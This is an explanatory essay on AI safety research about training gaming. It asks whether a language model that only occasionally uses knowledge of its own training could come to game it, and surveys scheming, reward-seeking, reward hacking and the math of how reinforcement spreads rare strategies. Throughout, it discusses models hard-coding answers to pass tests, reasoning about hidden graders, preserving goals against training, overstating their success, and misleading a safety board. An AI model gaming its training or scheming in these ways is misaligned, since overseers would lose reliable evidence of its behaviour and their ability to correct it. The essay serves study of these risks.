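# Whether Occasional Use of Self-Knowledge Is Enough for an AI Model to Game Its Training

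## What training gaming is, and the dispute over rarely used self-knowledge

Training gaming is a way for a language model to do well in training by working out what the training process rewards and aiming for that. AI safety researchers worry about it because good training results would then be weak evidence of how the model will act once nobody grades it. To game its training, a model has to use its self-knowledge, which is what it has learned about being a trained model and about how developers train, grade and monitor it. Language models have a good deal of this knowledge but often fail to use it. Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is because they disagree about what training does to a strategy that a model tries only occasionally.

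### How a model learns from reward

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a large body of text. Some of that text is about machine learning, so a pretrained model can already describe neural networks, rewards and tests.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives scores. For example, it might have to fix a function that converts meeting times from one city to another but gives wrong answers around the days when the clocks change. The model first writes out its reasoning, known as the chain of thought, then edits the code and submits it. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, in this case a program, then runs twelve tests that the model cannot see and returns a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 if any fails. On other tasks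 the grader may be a person or a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would judge the output.

The model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next words in each situation, so sixteen rollouts of the same task will differ. A common kind of training algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group average, then adjusts the network to make the words in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. The advantage of a way of acting is its reward minus the average reward for what the model does now. The adjustment usually applies to the chain of thought as well as the code, even though the grader checked only the code. It therefore makes reasoning that came before a passing answer a little more likely, whether or not anyone wanted the model to reason that way.

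### Gaming, hacking and scheming

Suppose that four of the sixteen rollouts pass all the tests:

- The model finds the faulty rule and corrects it.
- The model patches a few particular dates, out of a habit that paid off on earlier tasks, with no thought of the grader.
- The model reasons that the hidden tests probably cover the clock changes in March and October, and writes code that works on those days only.
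- The model reasons that the hidden tests are probably thorough, so that only a real repair will pass, and repairs the function properly.

All four rollouts earn the same reward. The two with reasoning about the hidden tests are training gaming, including the one that ends in a sound repair. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a model as gaming its training when it understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. Carlsmith compares such a model to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. The engineer is aiming at the reviews even if making good widgets is the surest way to get them.

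Patching dates out of habit is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the grader measures success, and it involves no self-knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI company OpenAI, makes the same distinction with an older case. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It collected reward without any representation of a grader.

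Training gaming also varies by motive. A model might value reward for its own sake, like an employee who enjoys a good review, or as a means to something else, like an employee who wants a good review in order to get a raise. Scheming is training gaming as a means to a longer-term goal, such as preserving the model's present goals or gaining influence later. Carlsmith reserves the word for models that seek power for themselves or for other AIs, and lists three prerequisites: the model understands its situation, it cares about what happens after the current task, and it believes that earning reward now will serve that concern. Such a goal might arise by itself and then survive training, or training might push the model towards it. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a schemer by its conduct, as a model that behaves as intended when it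 believes it is in training or under evaluation and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not.

### Early statements about unused self-knowledge

People have doubted whether models would use their self-knowledge for as long as the worry about training gaming has existed in its modern form. *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay by Cotra, described situational awareness as a cluster of skills that lie on a spectrum. Video game characters, which show no awareness of a world outside the game, are at the bottom. Dogs are well above them, since a dog can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren are higher still. Cotra put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, low on the spectrum. With the right prompt, GPT-3 would output that it was a language model from OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text about its own architecture and training,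 so Cotra called its knowledge "superficial and inconsistent."

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) wrote that language models had plenty of knowledge but "don't reliably apply that knowledge in all contexts". They reserved the term "situational awareness" for the skill of identifying knowledge relevant to the model itself and applying it when choosing actions. By that standard, a model that can recite facts about its training but never uses them has very little situational awareness.

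Neither text treated the shortfall as permanent. Ngo and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to reward the use of self-knowledge because a model that knows the limits of its knowledge gives better-calibrated answers, and one that knows its own abilities picks actions that succeed. Cotra thought that a model able to do machine learning research would find its own situation about as obvious as the fact that objects fall when dropped. Both were writing about models that are now several generations old. Højmark and colleagues report that by 2026, checkpoints (copies saved during training) of several leading models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward, with no special prompting.

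### The two arguments

Researchers call a measured difference between what a model can state or recognise and what it does a knowledge-action gap. The inertness argument starts from such gaps:

1. A model can game its training only if its self-knowledge affects what it does on training tasks. Possessing the knowledge is not enough.
2. Models show knowledge-action gaps, including gaps that concern their own situation.
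3. Self-knowledge will therefore seldom lead a model to try a gaming strategy, and when it does, the model's guess about what earns reward will often be wrong.
4. **A strategy that a model tries so seldom and so unreliably will stay marginal throughout training.**
5. Training gaming is therefore unlikely.

The occasional-integration reply takes its name from integration, the event of self-knowledge affecting what a model does on a given attempt:

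1. At the start of reinforcement learning, integration may well be rare.
2. Over a very large number of rollouts it will still happen sometimes, and some of the gaming attempts that result will earn more than the model's average reward.
3. Reinforcement makes whatever preceded above-average reward more likely, and this includes the reasoning.
4. Gaming can therefore grow from rare to common and then remain stable.
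5. Rarity at the start is therefore no sign that training gaming is unlikely.

The two sides disagree about the fourth premise of the inertness argument, in bold above. Someone who gives the reply can accept the first three, which describe a model at one moment. The fourth is a prediction about what further training will do to that model, so a test of a finished model's knowledge-action gap is not direct evidence for or against it.

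Cotra published an early form of the reply in 2022. The *Appendices* to the essay, published on the blog Cold Takes, discuss a hypothetical model that tampers with the records its graders see. Cotra wrote that even a single exploratory attempt "would be self-reinforcing" unless people discovered and penalised it. Cotra also described the kind of evidence that would support the other side. Researchers might show that a model can recognise the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different domains would show that training can leave a useful and rewarded ability unused, which is very nearly what the fourth premise requires.

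The reply's third premise also needs support. When the rollout that handled only March and October earns its reward, the update might strengthen the general practice of asking what the hidden tests contain, or it might strengthen only the tendency to patch dates. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a skeptic calls the first outcome "flexible reward-pursuit" and the second "reward-instilled reflexes". The skeptic's example is the tendency of Opus, a model from the company Anthropic, to make its work look more successful than it is. According to the skeptic, it is easy to get Opus to understand that a user dislikes this but nearly impossible to get it to stop, whereas a model pursuing the user's approval would presumably have stopped.

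This is good support for the second premise of the inertness argument, though it concerns what a user wants, not what a grader rewards. It also does not fully establish the skeptic's claim of inertness, because in the discussion under *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the same person accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

### How often a model guesses, and how well

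The third premise of the inertness argument conflates two quantities that can vary independently. The integration rate, p, is the share of attempts on which integration leads the model to try a gaming strategy. Reliability, q, is the share of those gaming attempts on which the model correctly guesses what earns reward. Skeptics mean that p is low when they call the use of self-knowledge sparse, and that q is low when they call it unreliable.

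Suppose two models work on the meeting-time function, and each passes the tests on 40% of the rollouts in which it does honest work. The first almost always just looks for the fault. On one rollout in a thousand it reasons about the hidden tests, and it guesses right nine times in ten because the days when the clocks change are such an obvious guess. The second speculates about the grader on six rollouts in ten and is mostly wrong. It assumes that the grader counts comments or looks for certain keywords, and writes its code to suit. For simplicity, a right guess always passes and a wrong one always fails. The invented figures for 10,000 rollouts are as follows.

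| | Seldom games, guesses well | Often games, guesses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Integration rate (p) | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Reliability (q) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gaming attempts | 10 | 6,000 |
| Gaming attempts that pass | 9 | 600 |
| Average reward over all rollouts | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Advantage of gaming | +0.50 | −0.12 |

The model that often games has more than sixty times as many successes as the other model, but training pushes it away from gaming because its gaming attempts do worse than its average. Training pushes the other model towards gaming, even though it has only nine successes. A low p and a low q therefore give the skeptic different arguments. A low p leaves training little gaming to reinforce at first, while a low q can make gaming a losing strategy, which is the more serious obstacle for the reply.

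How low q must be depends on how often honest work passes. If the function were so complicated that honest work passed on only 2% of rollouts, a guess that was right one time in ten would already be the better strategy.

Real models make both kinds of error. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, describes how a model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to every instruction, including dangerous ones. Misjudging what the test rewards is a failure of q. Højmark and colleagues note that continued training typically reduces mistakes about what a grader rewards, so a low q early in a run may not last.

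### Knowing, reasoning, acting and scheming

Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns what a model knows, whether it reasons about the grader, whether it acts on that reasoning, or whether it schemes. A model can do any of these without doing the next.

A model can know something but fail to recall it when it is relevant. Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented documents about the coding style that graders prefer. In early trials, the models answered correctly when asked directly about the preference, but they often failed to recall it when writing code. A high score on questions about graders therefore doesn't show how often a model recalls that knowledge during a task.

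A model can also reason about the grader without changing its behaviour. The OpenAI post uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario of the task, whether or not that reasoning affects what the model does. Such reasoning became more frequent during part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. But in one test, where the model had a chance to mislead a safety board about its earlier survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. This is weaker evidence that the reasoning had no effect than it looks, because thoughts about oversight could make a model more honest on one rollout and more evasive on another, leaving the overall rate unchanged.

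The frequency of metagaming does not measure p either. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from deployment, where no task reward is at stake, and they count visible reasoning rather than attempts at gaming.

A model may also act on a belief about its grader that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking causally, as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To test for this with the meeting-time function, a researcher could lead the model to believe that the grader also favours short code, then check whether the code gets shorter. If it does, the belief affected the code, regardless of what the chain of thought contains.

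Even a clear result of that kind would not establish scheming, because the definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both a model that seeks reward for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something later. A model that repairs the function for March and October alone may be aiming only to pass those twelve tests, but a schemer might submit the same code to keep training from altering a goal it already has. An investigator would need evidence about that goal to tell the two apart.

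## Arguments that occasional use is enough, and arguments that it is not

Gaming becomes a lasting part of a model's behavior only if it appears on at least one rollout, grows more common, and then persists through the rest of training. The occasional-integration reply is right only if gaming can get through all three steps, so a barrier at any one of them is enough for the inertness argument. Most of the literature is about scheming, but several objections that are strong against scheming are weak against a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

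### Appearing at least once

If a model used its self-knowledge to game training in one of every million rollouts, a run of ten million rollouts would contain about ten gaming attempts. Their possible effects depend partly on the motive behind them, and Carlsmith describes two main ways a model could acquire a schemer's motive.

One route to gaming begins when the model picks up a long-term goal for unrelated reasons. For example, curiosity might help on many tasks and become a general drive. Once the model also understands how training works, it has a reason to earn high reward for the sake of that goal, and training reinforces the goal along with the gaming. Carlsmith thinks the origin of the goal is one of the weaker parts of this account. Training gives no direct reward for caring about what happens after a task ends, and developers can train such a goal out while the model still lacks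 self-knowledge. They could offer a model that wants gold coins a choice between some now and more later, and penalise it for waiting. A model that understood its situation might recognise the offer as training and take the coins now.

On the other route, training creates the goal because scheming is an easy way to improve. If a model's goals only roughly match the reward, correcting them one task at a time is slow, whereas almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal would give the model a reason to pursue high reward on every task. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, makes tiny changes, and each has to raise reward. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny tweak to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with their family could produce a person devoted to the distant future. That seems unlikely, though Carlsmith adds that people had similar doubts that the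 eye could have evolved.

Occasional integration could avoid this difficulty. A tiny change cannot create the practice of reasoning about hidden tests, but it can make one that already occurs on one rollout in a thousand slightly more frequent. Carlsmith describes a case in which one long-term drive among many starts to prompt some gaming, and gradient descent then devotes more of the network to that drive because each increase earns a little more reward. This addresses the problem of small steps but doesn't explain where the long-term drive comes from. A model that wants reward for its own sake needs no such drive, so training can reach it more easily.

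An older objection is that thoughts about reward will not affect behaviour in the first place. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that an agent will not make decisions in order to get reinforced if its thoughts about getting reinforced have never themselves earned reinforcement. This is persuasive for a program that learns a game from scratch. But a language model's training text includes many accounts of students working out what examiners want, so the model can produce similar reasoning about its own tests, and act on it, before reinforcement has ever favoured doing so.

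A better objection is that a very low rate may amount to zero in practice. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen writes that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying various reward hacks that would have increased their reward. If graders penalize a model for a crude hack a few times early in training, it may also never try the subtler version that would have received more reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could use this. Training can only reward or penalize the motives that a model explores, so shaping exploration might shape the motives without blocking access to high reward.

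In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025), Fabien Roger gives reasons to expect a very low starting rate. Roger starts from the observation that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 shows no scheming in what it writes on ordinary training tasks. Bronson Schoen, who works on the same question, disputes how far that observation extends to other models.

Roger's first explanation is that reasoning models learned to reason from human text, where people who work very hard on a maths problem are hardly ever doing so as part of a plot. Written reasoning that starts out human-like therefore tends to continue in a mostly benign way. Roger expects this influence to last because attempts to replace written reasoning with something less human have had poor results. He admits, however, that the argument depends heavily on how future models work.

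The second explanation is that the same network produces the final answer, short reasoning and long reasoning. A developer could in principle train a different personality into each, but without strong pressure to separate them, the personalities will probably be similar. A model that is pleasant and straightforward in its answers will probably be the same in its long private reasoning. Training the visible answers would then give developers some influence over reasoning they never grade.

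Both arguments are mainly about motive. Human text describes few people who do excellent work for years in order to seize power, but many people, most of them pleasant, who wonder what will be on the exam. A model could bring that attitude into its reasoning and still fit the benign human pattern. In the discussion under the essay, Roger accepts that current models are motivated to solve the task in a way that is related to training gaming, but thinks they lack the systematic use of self-knowledge that would make scheming more likely. The two arguments are therefore good reasons to expect few schemers at the start, but much weaker reasons to expect that no rollout will contain a guess about the grader.

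### Growing

The argument that gaming will grow once it has appeared rests on a general principle that Mallen calls the behavioral selection model. The model describes training in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI model that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the AI model would act differently without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead to its own selection. For example, a robot might have a circuit that makes it reach for any rubbish in view. If picking up rubbish earns reward, the circuit gains influence even if nobody has identified it.

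To predict which patterns will win, Mallen draws a diagram of causes and effects for a coding model. The model's actions affect how many tests pass and what score a reward model gives. Those two results determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when people come to use the model. Mallen then asks which motives would lead to the most reward, and finds three kinds:

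- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something closely tied to being selected, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want something that they can get only if training selects them, such as long-term power.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, such as a liking for passing tests in one setting and for flattering the reader in another, which together happen to earn high reward.

Fitness-seekers and schemers both game their training if they pursue selection by reasoning about it. A kludge need not game its training, and a proponent of the inertness argument would expect to find a kludge. At their best, all three behave almost identically during training, so selection by reward alone cannot separate them. The outcome then depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, which are all the other influences on what a network tends to learn. Simplicity may favour one general motive over many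 narrow ones, while speed may favour the narrow ones, which need less reasoning.

Mallen's main argument against kludges is that a model facing a new kind of task has no narrow motive that fits, but it may know what would earn reward. If it succeeds by using that knowledge, this strengthens a general pattern that helps on the next unfamiliar task. Similarly, when language models learn from text, a rule that helps to predict many passages is reinforced more than the memory of one passage. Young and others at the research group Geodesic also expect reinforcement learning to select for an early form of training gaming.

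The argument weakens if training tasks are much alike. Mallen points out that developers might use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each would be enough. *Physics of RL* (2026), a LessWrong post, similarly derives from a set of equations that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to take over. That result assumes that reasoning about reward carries over well between tasks, which a skeptic can deny and only experiments could settle.

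Rewarded behaviour can also spread without gaming. Suppose a test for the meeting-time function contains a mistake, and a model loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the wrong answer the test expects. Training might make the model care more about reward, but Mallen notes that it might instead lead the model to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. A model with that belief would hard-code answers with good intentions, and would stop if someone convinced it that the developers disapproved.

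Honest practice can also stop rare gaming from spreading. In the earlier example of a model that seldom games but guesses well, the model works honestly in 999 of every 1,000 rollouts. If that practice raises the pass rate of honest work from 40% to gaming's 90% before gaming becomes common, training no longer favors gaming. Gaming is therefore more likely to spread on tasks that stay hard, or on tasks whose graders have faults that let gaming pass where honest work would not.

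#### Habits that carry out a gaming policy

The inertness argument seems to assume that a model has to work out on each rollout what the grader rewards. Vivek Hebbar, another AI safety researcher, has proposed that a training gamer could leave most of its work to learned habits. Carlsmith's engineer, who wants good performance reviews, does not think about the review each time they write an email. The engineer noticed some time ago that managers like short emails, and now writes short ones out of habit.

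A model might similarly conclude in a few early rollouts that hidden tests concentrate on the days when the clocks change. Training then strengthens the habit of handling those days first, and in later rollouts the model follows the habit without thinking about the grader. It would still be following a gaming policy as long as it would drop the habit when it recognised that a new grader rewarded something else. Mallen describes Hebbar's condition as requiring the model to know when to override its habits, since otherwise it would behave no differently from a kludge.

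If this is right, gaming needs considerably less fresh integration than it first appears to. A model needs enough to form the habits and enough to notice when they stop working. Someone who counted explicit thoughts about the grader late in training could find very few and wrongly conclude that gaming had stopped. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), which Mallen also wrote, makes a similar point about a model that seeks reward for each single action: it could cache most of the reasoning instead of repeating it each time.

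Habits also weaken the objection that gaming takes too much reasoning. Roger quotes an illustrative calculation by Carlsmith in which a schemer uses ten of its nearly 10,000 available reasoning steps, about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to game its training. Roger doubts that even this matters for models like DeepSeek R1, which reason at length and are under little pressure to be brief.

The override is the weak point of Hebbar's account. If the existing habits suit every training task, a model that would override them when they did not suit a task would earn the same reward as a model that could not, so training would not favor the first. Varied tasks would exercise the override, so Hebbar's account depends on variety for the same reason Mallen's argument does.

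#### How much reinforcement can teach, and how well a model can guess

Roger's third argument is that reinforcement learning adds too little information to turn a model into a schemer. A base model can learn to reason like the reasoning model built from it by training on a few megabytes of that model's transcripts. A randomly initialized network could not learn what the base model knows from any dataset that small. Roger thinks most of what reinforcement learning adds is skill at particular kinds of problem. DeepSeek R1 was probably trying as hard as it could ten steps into a run of about 10,000, so the other 99.9% of the run went into learning which methods work. Roger estimates that learning to try hard and use existing knowledge takes a few kilobytes of information at most.

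Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can teach a model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, describes experiments in which weak or even random rewards improved mathematical reasoning, apparently because they activated methods the model had already learned in pretraining. It also describes work in which models trained for longer, with periodic resets, developed strategies that the base model lacked.

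The first set of results is consistent with Roger's picture but gives the inertness argument little support. If reinforcement mostly brings out what a model can already do, it could bring out gaming too, since under the reply's premise the model already games its training occasionally. Singling out an option with a probability of one in a thousand takes only about ten bits, and a kilobyte contains 8,000. The limit on information would be a barrier if a model had to learn gaming separately for each task or learn a schemer's motive from nothing.

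Roger anticipates that a few kilobytes might be enough to point a model towards scheming, so the case depends on a fourth argument, that models do not know how developers will grade them and that guessing is hard. It may be more efficient for training to produce a personality that happens to try in the right way than one that works out what the right way is. This is the most serious of Roger's four arguments against growth because it is a claim that reliability, q, is low.

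The strength of this argument depends on the task. Roger accepts that models with much better knowledge of what earns reward would be more worrying, although such knowledge might also make it easier for training to find a benign personality that earns the same rewards. Roger worries most about training that would reward a robust form of sycophancy, in which the model has to guess what result its developers hope for and then supply consistent evidence for it that holds up under their questions. Training on such tasks would improve the model's ability to guess what the grader wants.

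In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra puts the burden of proof on skeptics by asking them for many correct predictions of what training leaves unused. Cotra argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to game its training is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short of the best available strategy. The demand is fair when gaming clearly earns more reward than honest work and the model has found it. When neither is known, a skeptic can doubt that the model will game its training without assuming any special failure of gradient descent, because training may not have sampled the strategy or the strategy may not earn more reward.

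### Roger's predictions

Roger partly meets Cotra's demand by making six numbered predictions. The probabilities are for well-run versions of specific experiments, and Roger is often more confident in the general claim behind an experiment than in its result.

| | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If a model starts out scheming, for example because its reasoning opens with a short scheming passage, as much reinforcement as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received would not remove the scheming, even with a mild penalty on length. | 75% |
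| 2 | If a model starts out guessing about its situation and its rewards on every rollout, reinforcement will quickly make the guesses mostly correct. It will not make the reasoning look much more malicious or much more calculating. | 75% |
| 3 | Reasoning will stay human-like enough that people could decipher it about every 1,000 steps and train the model on their version, with performance remaining high. | 80% for all current models; 50% for the first AI that speeds up safety research tenfold |
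| 4 | Teaching a model to scheme when it reasons and behave nicely when it does not will take at least 1.5 times as many samples as training in one mode alone. | 80% |
| 5 | Telling a model to think about the process that produced its finetuning examples will not help it learn from fewer of them. | 90% |
| 6 | Models will not develop new languages during reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro will understand the topics in at least 99% of the reasoning of ordinary models trained in 2025 and 2026. | 70% |

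The predictions about human-like reasoning, shared personality and readable language (3, 4 and 6) support the claim that scheming will rarely appear. The prediction about finetuning (5) supports the claim that gaming does not help a model that lacks the facts it would need to exploit. Roger expects the same for reinforcement learning, but only where the model and the tasks are realistic.

The first two predictions support the reply that occasional integration is enough. If Roger is right, a scheming model would stay a schemer through a lot of training, and a model that games constantly but badly would soon learn to game well. A model that games rarely might not benefit from the improvement in guessing, because it would get very little practice. On Roger's account, the main protection against scheming is that models do not start out scheming, and a finished model's failure to use its self-knowledge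 would matter less than what it explored during training.

Roger estimates about a 15% chance of scheming in the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the roughly 25% that Roger might have guessed in 2022. The estimate accounts for whatever precautions developers take, and Roger still describes it as high. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% is for a model trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks, so the gap between 25% and 15% doesn't measure how much the two disagree. Both estimates are for scheming rather than training gaming in general, so someone could accept Roger's 15% and still think models will probably game their training because they want the reward.

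### Persisting

Once gaming has become common, it can last because it keeps earning reward. Carlsmith thinks the most likely way for a schemer to arise is for training to find a suitable goal by chance early on and then stay there, because any small change away from it would lower reward. Roger's first prediction also implies that training can leave a suboptimal pattern in place for a long time if it finds nothing clearly better.

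The best objection to the claim that occasional use is enough is that a model that games on 5% of its rollouts is still trained on its ungamed behaviour in the other 95%. Suppose that it has a long-term goal of spreading a particular software library, and that using the library makes the meeting-time function fail more of its tests. On 5% of rollouts, the model reasons that training will alter its goal if it uses the library, so it leaves the library out. On the other 95%, it doesn't reason about training, uses the library and loses reward. Those rollouts give training ample opportunity to weaken the model's preference for the library, and the model's caution on the other 5% does nothing to prevent this.

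Occasional integration is therefore a poor way to protect a goal. A schemer of this kind needs to prevent its goal from lowering its reward on nearly every task where the goal could show. The exception is a goal that has no effect on the model's work when it isn't gaming its training. If the library passed the tests as well as any alternative, the reward would create no pressure to remove the model's preference for it.

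Even a model that gamed its training on every rollout might not keep its goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts their brain to make them better at stacking. That person might well end up obsessed with bricks, or preferring different charities. A long-term goal that motivates gaming could also drift. Many other long-term goals would produce the same behaviour, so training does little to preserve the original one.

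A related objection applies to a model that has both an honest motive and a scheming one, either of which can lead it to do what the grader rewards. The scheming motive sometimes leads the model to defect, perhaps because the model mistakes a training task for a real opportunity. The scheming motive therefore produces rewarded behaviour slightly less reliably than the honest one, and training may gradually shift influence to the honest motive, even if that motive was much weaker at first.

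Small differences in how reliably two motives lead to rewarded actions can add up quickly. Suppose the honest motive always leads to the rewarded action and the scheming motive does so 98% of the time. If training divides credit in proportion to how well each motive predicts the action, each rewarded action multiplies the scheming motive's strength relative to the honest one by 0.98. A scheming motive that began a thousand times stronger than the honest one would be about 24 times weaker after 500 such actions. Real training may not divide credit this way, and the effect vanishes for a schemer that never defects during training. The objection is strongest against a schemer with unreliable self-knowledge, which is the kind the reply assumes.

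Redwood Research describes another pressure that applies even to a schemer that never makes a mistake. Such a model needs machinery to check whether high reward still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the machinery has no use there and may degrade, leaving a model that seeks reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. Relying on habits increases this risk. When a schemer consults its long-term goal less often, gaming its training takes less reasoning, but training also does less to maintain the connection between the goal and the gaming.

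These pressures do much less harm to a model that pursues reward for its own sake. It has no further goal that the other 95% of rollouts could weaken, and no reason to stop pursuing reward. When it fails to use its self-knowledge, it may lose some reward on that rollout, but the next successful use strengthens the same motive as before. Unfamiliar tasks give it practice at overriding habits that no longer earn reward. Honest practice may still remove its advantage, so this kind of gaming may not last, but it can start from occasional use of self-knowledge and survive long periods without it.

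Some schemers could also tolerate the loss of their original goals. Carlsmith considers models that want AIs in general to gain influence, or that expect later models to share their values anyway. Such models would have less need to protect a particular goal from training. Carlsmith finds several of these possibilities more speculative. Some of them also require quite specific motives, which weakens the argument that scheming is likely because almost any long-term goal would lead to it.

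For reward-seekers, the greater threat may come from developers. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept if it believes the offer, and so reveal itself. Redwood Research warns that if developers then train against what they found, they could end up with a model that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that will give up reward to stay in use. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen judges that the misalignment of current models, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, and that fitness-seekers are in many ways notably safer than classic schemers.

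## Mathematical models of how reinforcement treats a rare strategy

How long reinforcement learning takes to make a rare but better strategy common depends on how much extra reward the strategy earns and how the training algorithm treats rare behaviour. Under two simple update rules, the better strategy eventually dominates, but if it starts in one rollout in 10,000, this can take a thousand times longer under one rule than the other.

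### The basic case

Suppose that a model games its training with probability p and otherwise works honestly, and that gaming earns D more reward on average. In the earlier example of a model that seldom games but guesses well, p is 0.001 and D is 0.5. In this simplified illustration, training changes only p.

A network does not store probabilities directly. It produces scores, and a fixed function turns them into probabilities. For a choice between two options, one score x, called the logit, is enough:

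p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −4.6 gives 1% and −9.2 gives 0.01%.

Plain gradient ascent moves the logit in proportion to the slope of the average reward. The average reward is the honest reward plus pD, and a small change in x changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The logit therefore moves at the speed

dx/dt = k D p(1 − p)

where k depends on the learning rate. Converting this back into a change in probability brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time:

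dp/dt = k D p²(1 − p)²

The other rule, replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. A type's share of a population grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Gaming beats the average reward by (1 − p)D, so

dp/dt = k D p(1 − p)

Integrating each equation gives the time until gaming reaches 50%, in units of 1/(kD). This time is 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p) under plain gradient ascent and ln((1 − p)/p) under replicator dynamics, where p is now the starting rate.

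| Starting rate | Plain gradient ascent | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 9.2 |

A strategy that starts ten times rarer needs 2.3 more units of time to become common under replicator dynamics, but about ten times as long under plain gradient ascent.

The constant k can differ between the two rules, so a fairer comparison sets both to move a common strategy at the same speed. Suppose that either rule takes ten training steps to raise gaming from 50% to 60%. Gaming that starts at 1% would then take about 660 steps to reach 50% under plain gradient ascent, and about 110 under replicator dynamics. If it starts at 0.01%, it would take about 61,000 steps and 230 steps respectively. The reinforcement learning run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about 10,000 steps. On these invented numbers, a run of that length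 would be more than long enough for the rarer strategy to become dominant under replicator dynamics, but the strategy would barely grow under plain gradient ascent.

Growth under plain gradient ascent is also very uneven. Gaming takes 10,017 units of time to climb from 0.01% to 50%, and the first doubling, to 0.02%, takes about half of that. When 99% of the time has passed, gaming is still at only about 1%. Someone inspecting checkpoints would see almost no gaming for most of the run and then a sudden rise, although D stayed the same throughout.

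### Which rule real training resembles

In most respects, the algorithms that train language models are closer to plain gradient ascent than to replicator dynamics. When a model samples a gaming rollout that scores well, the update raises the logits of the words in that rollout by an ordinary amount, however unlikely they were. If gaming occurs on one rollout in 10,000, these updates are equally rare. Under replicator dynamics, a rare strategy's logit rises as fast as a common one's, so to match that, each rare success would have to count 10,000 times as much.

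Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, proposed an algorithm that removes the extra factor of p by skipping one step in the gradient calculation. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the correction for how often the model samples an action cancels out of the ordinary update but stays in the replicator version, so the replicator version's updates are noisier.

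Learning can be slow to revive a rare strategy even when the learner doesn't have to sample it to see its payoff. Hennes and colleagues showed this in a coin-matching game where the learner saw the payoff of every action on every round. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, the gradient learner had made tails so improbable that it adapted slowly. When the researchers added a third action that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm closely related to replicator dynamics, stayed constant.

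This matters for gaming because developers might add tasks late in training that reward a hack made rare by early penalties. Under plain gradient ascent, those penalties would continue to delay the hack long after the reason for them had gone.

#### Adjusting for the spread of rewards

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the rollouts in a group as described earlier but also divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this changes the growth equation. The factor p²(1 − p)² remains, but the division by the spread can partly offset it. If one strategy always passes and the other always fails, the result is

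dp/dt = k p^1.5(1 − p)^1.5

The reason is that a pass stands out more when nearly every other rollout fails. In a group of sixteen, each pass gets a normalised advantage of 1 if eight rollouts pass, but about 3.9 if only one does. By this equation, gaming would take about 20 units of time to reach 50% from a starting rate of 1%, and about 200 from 0.01%.

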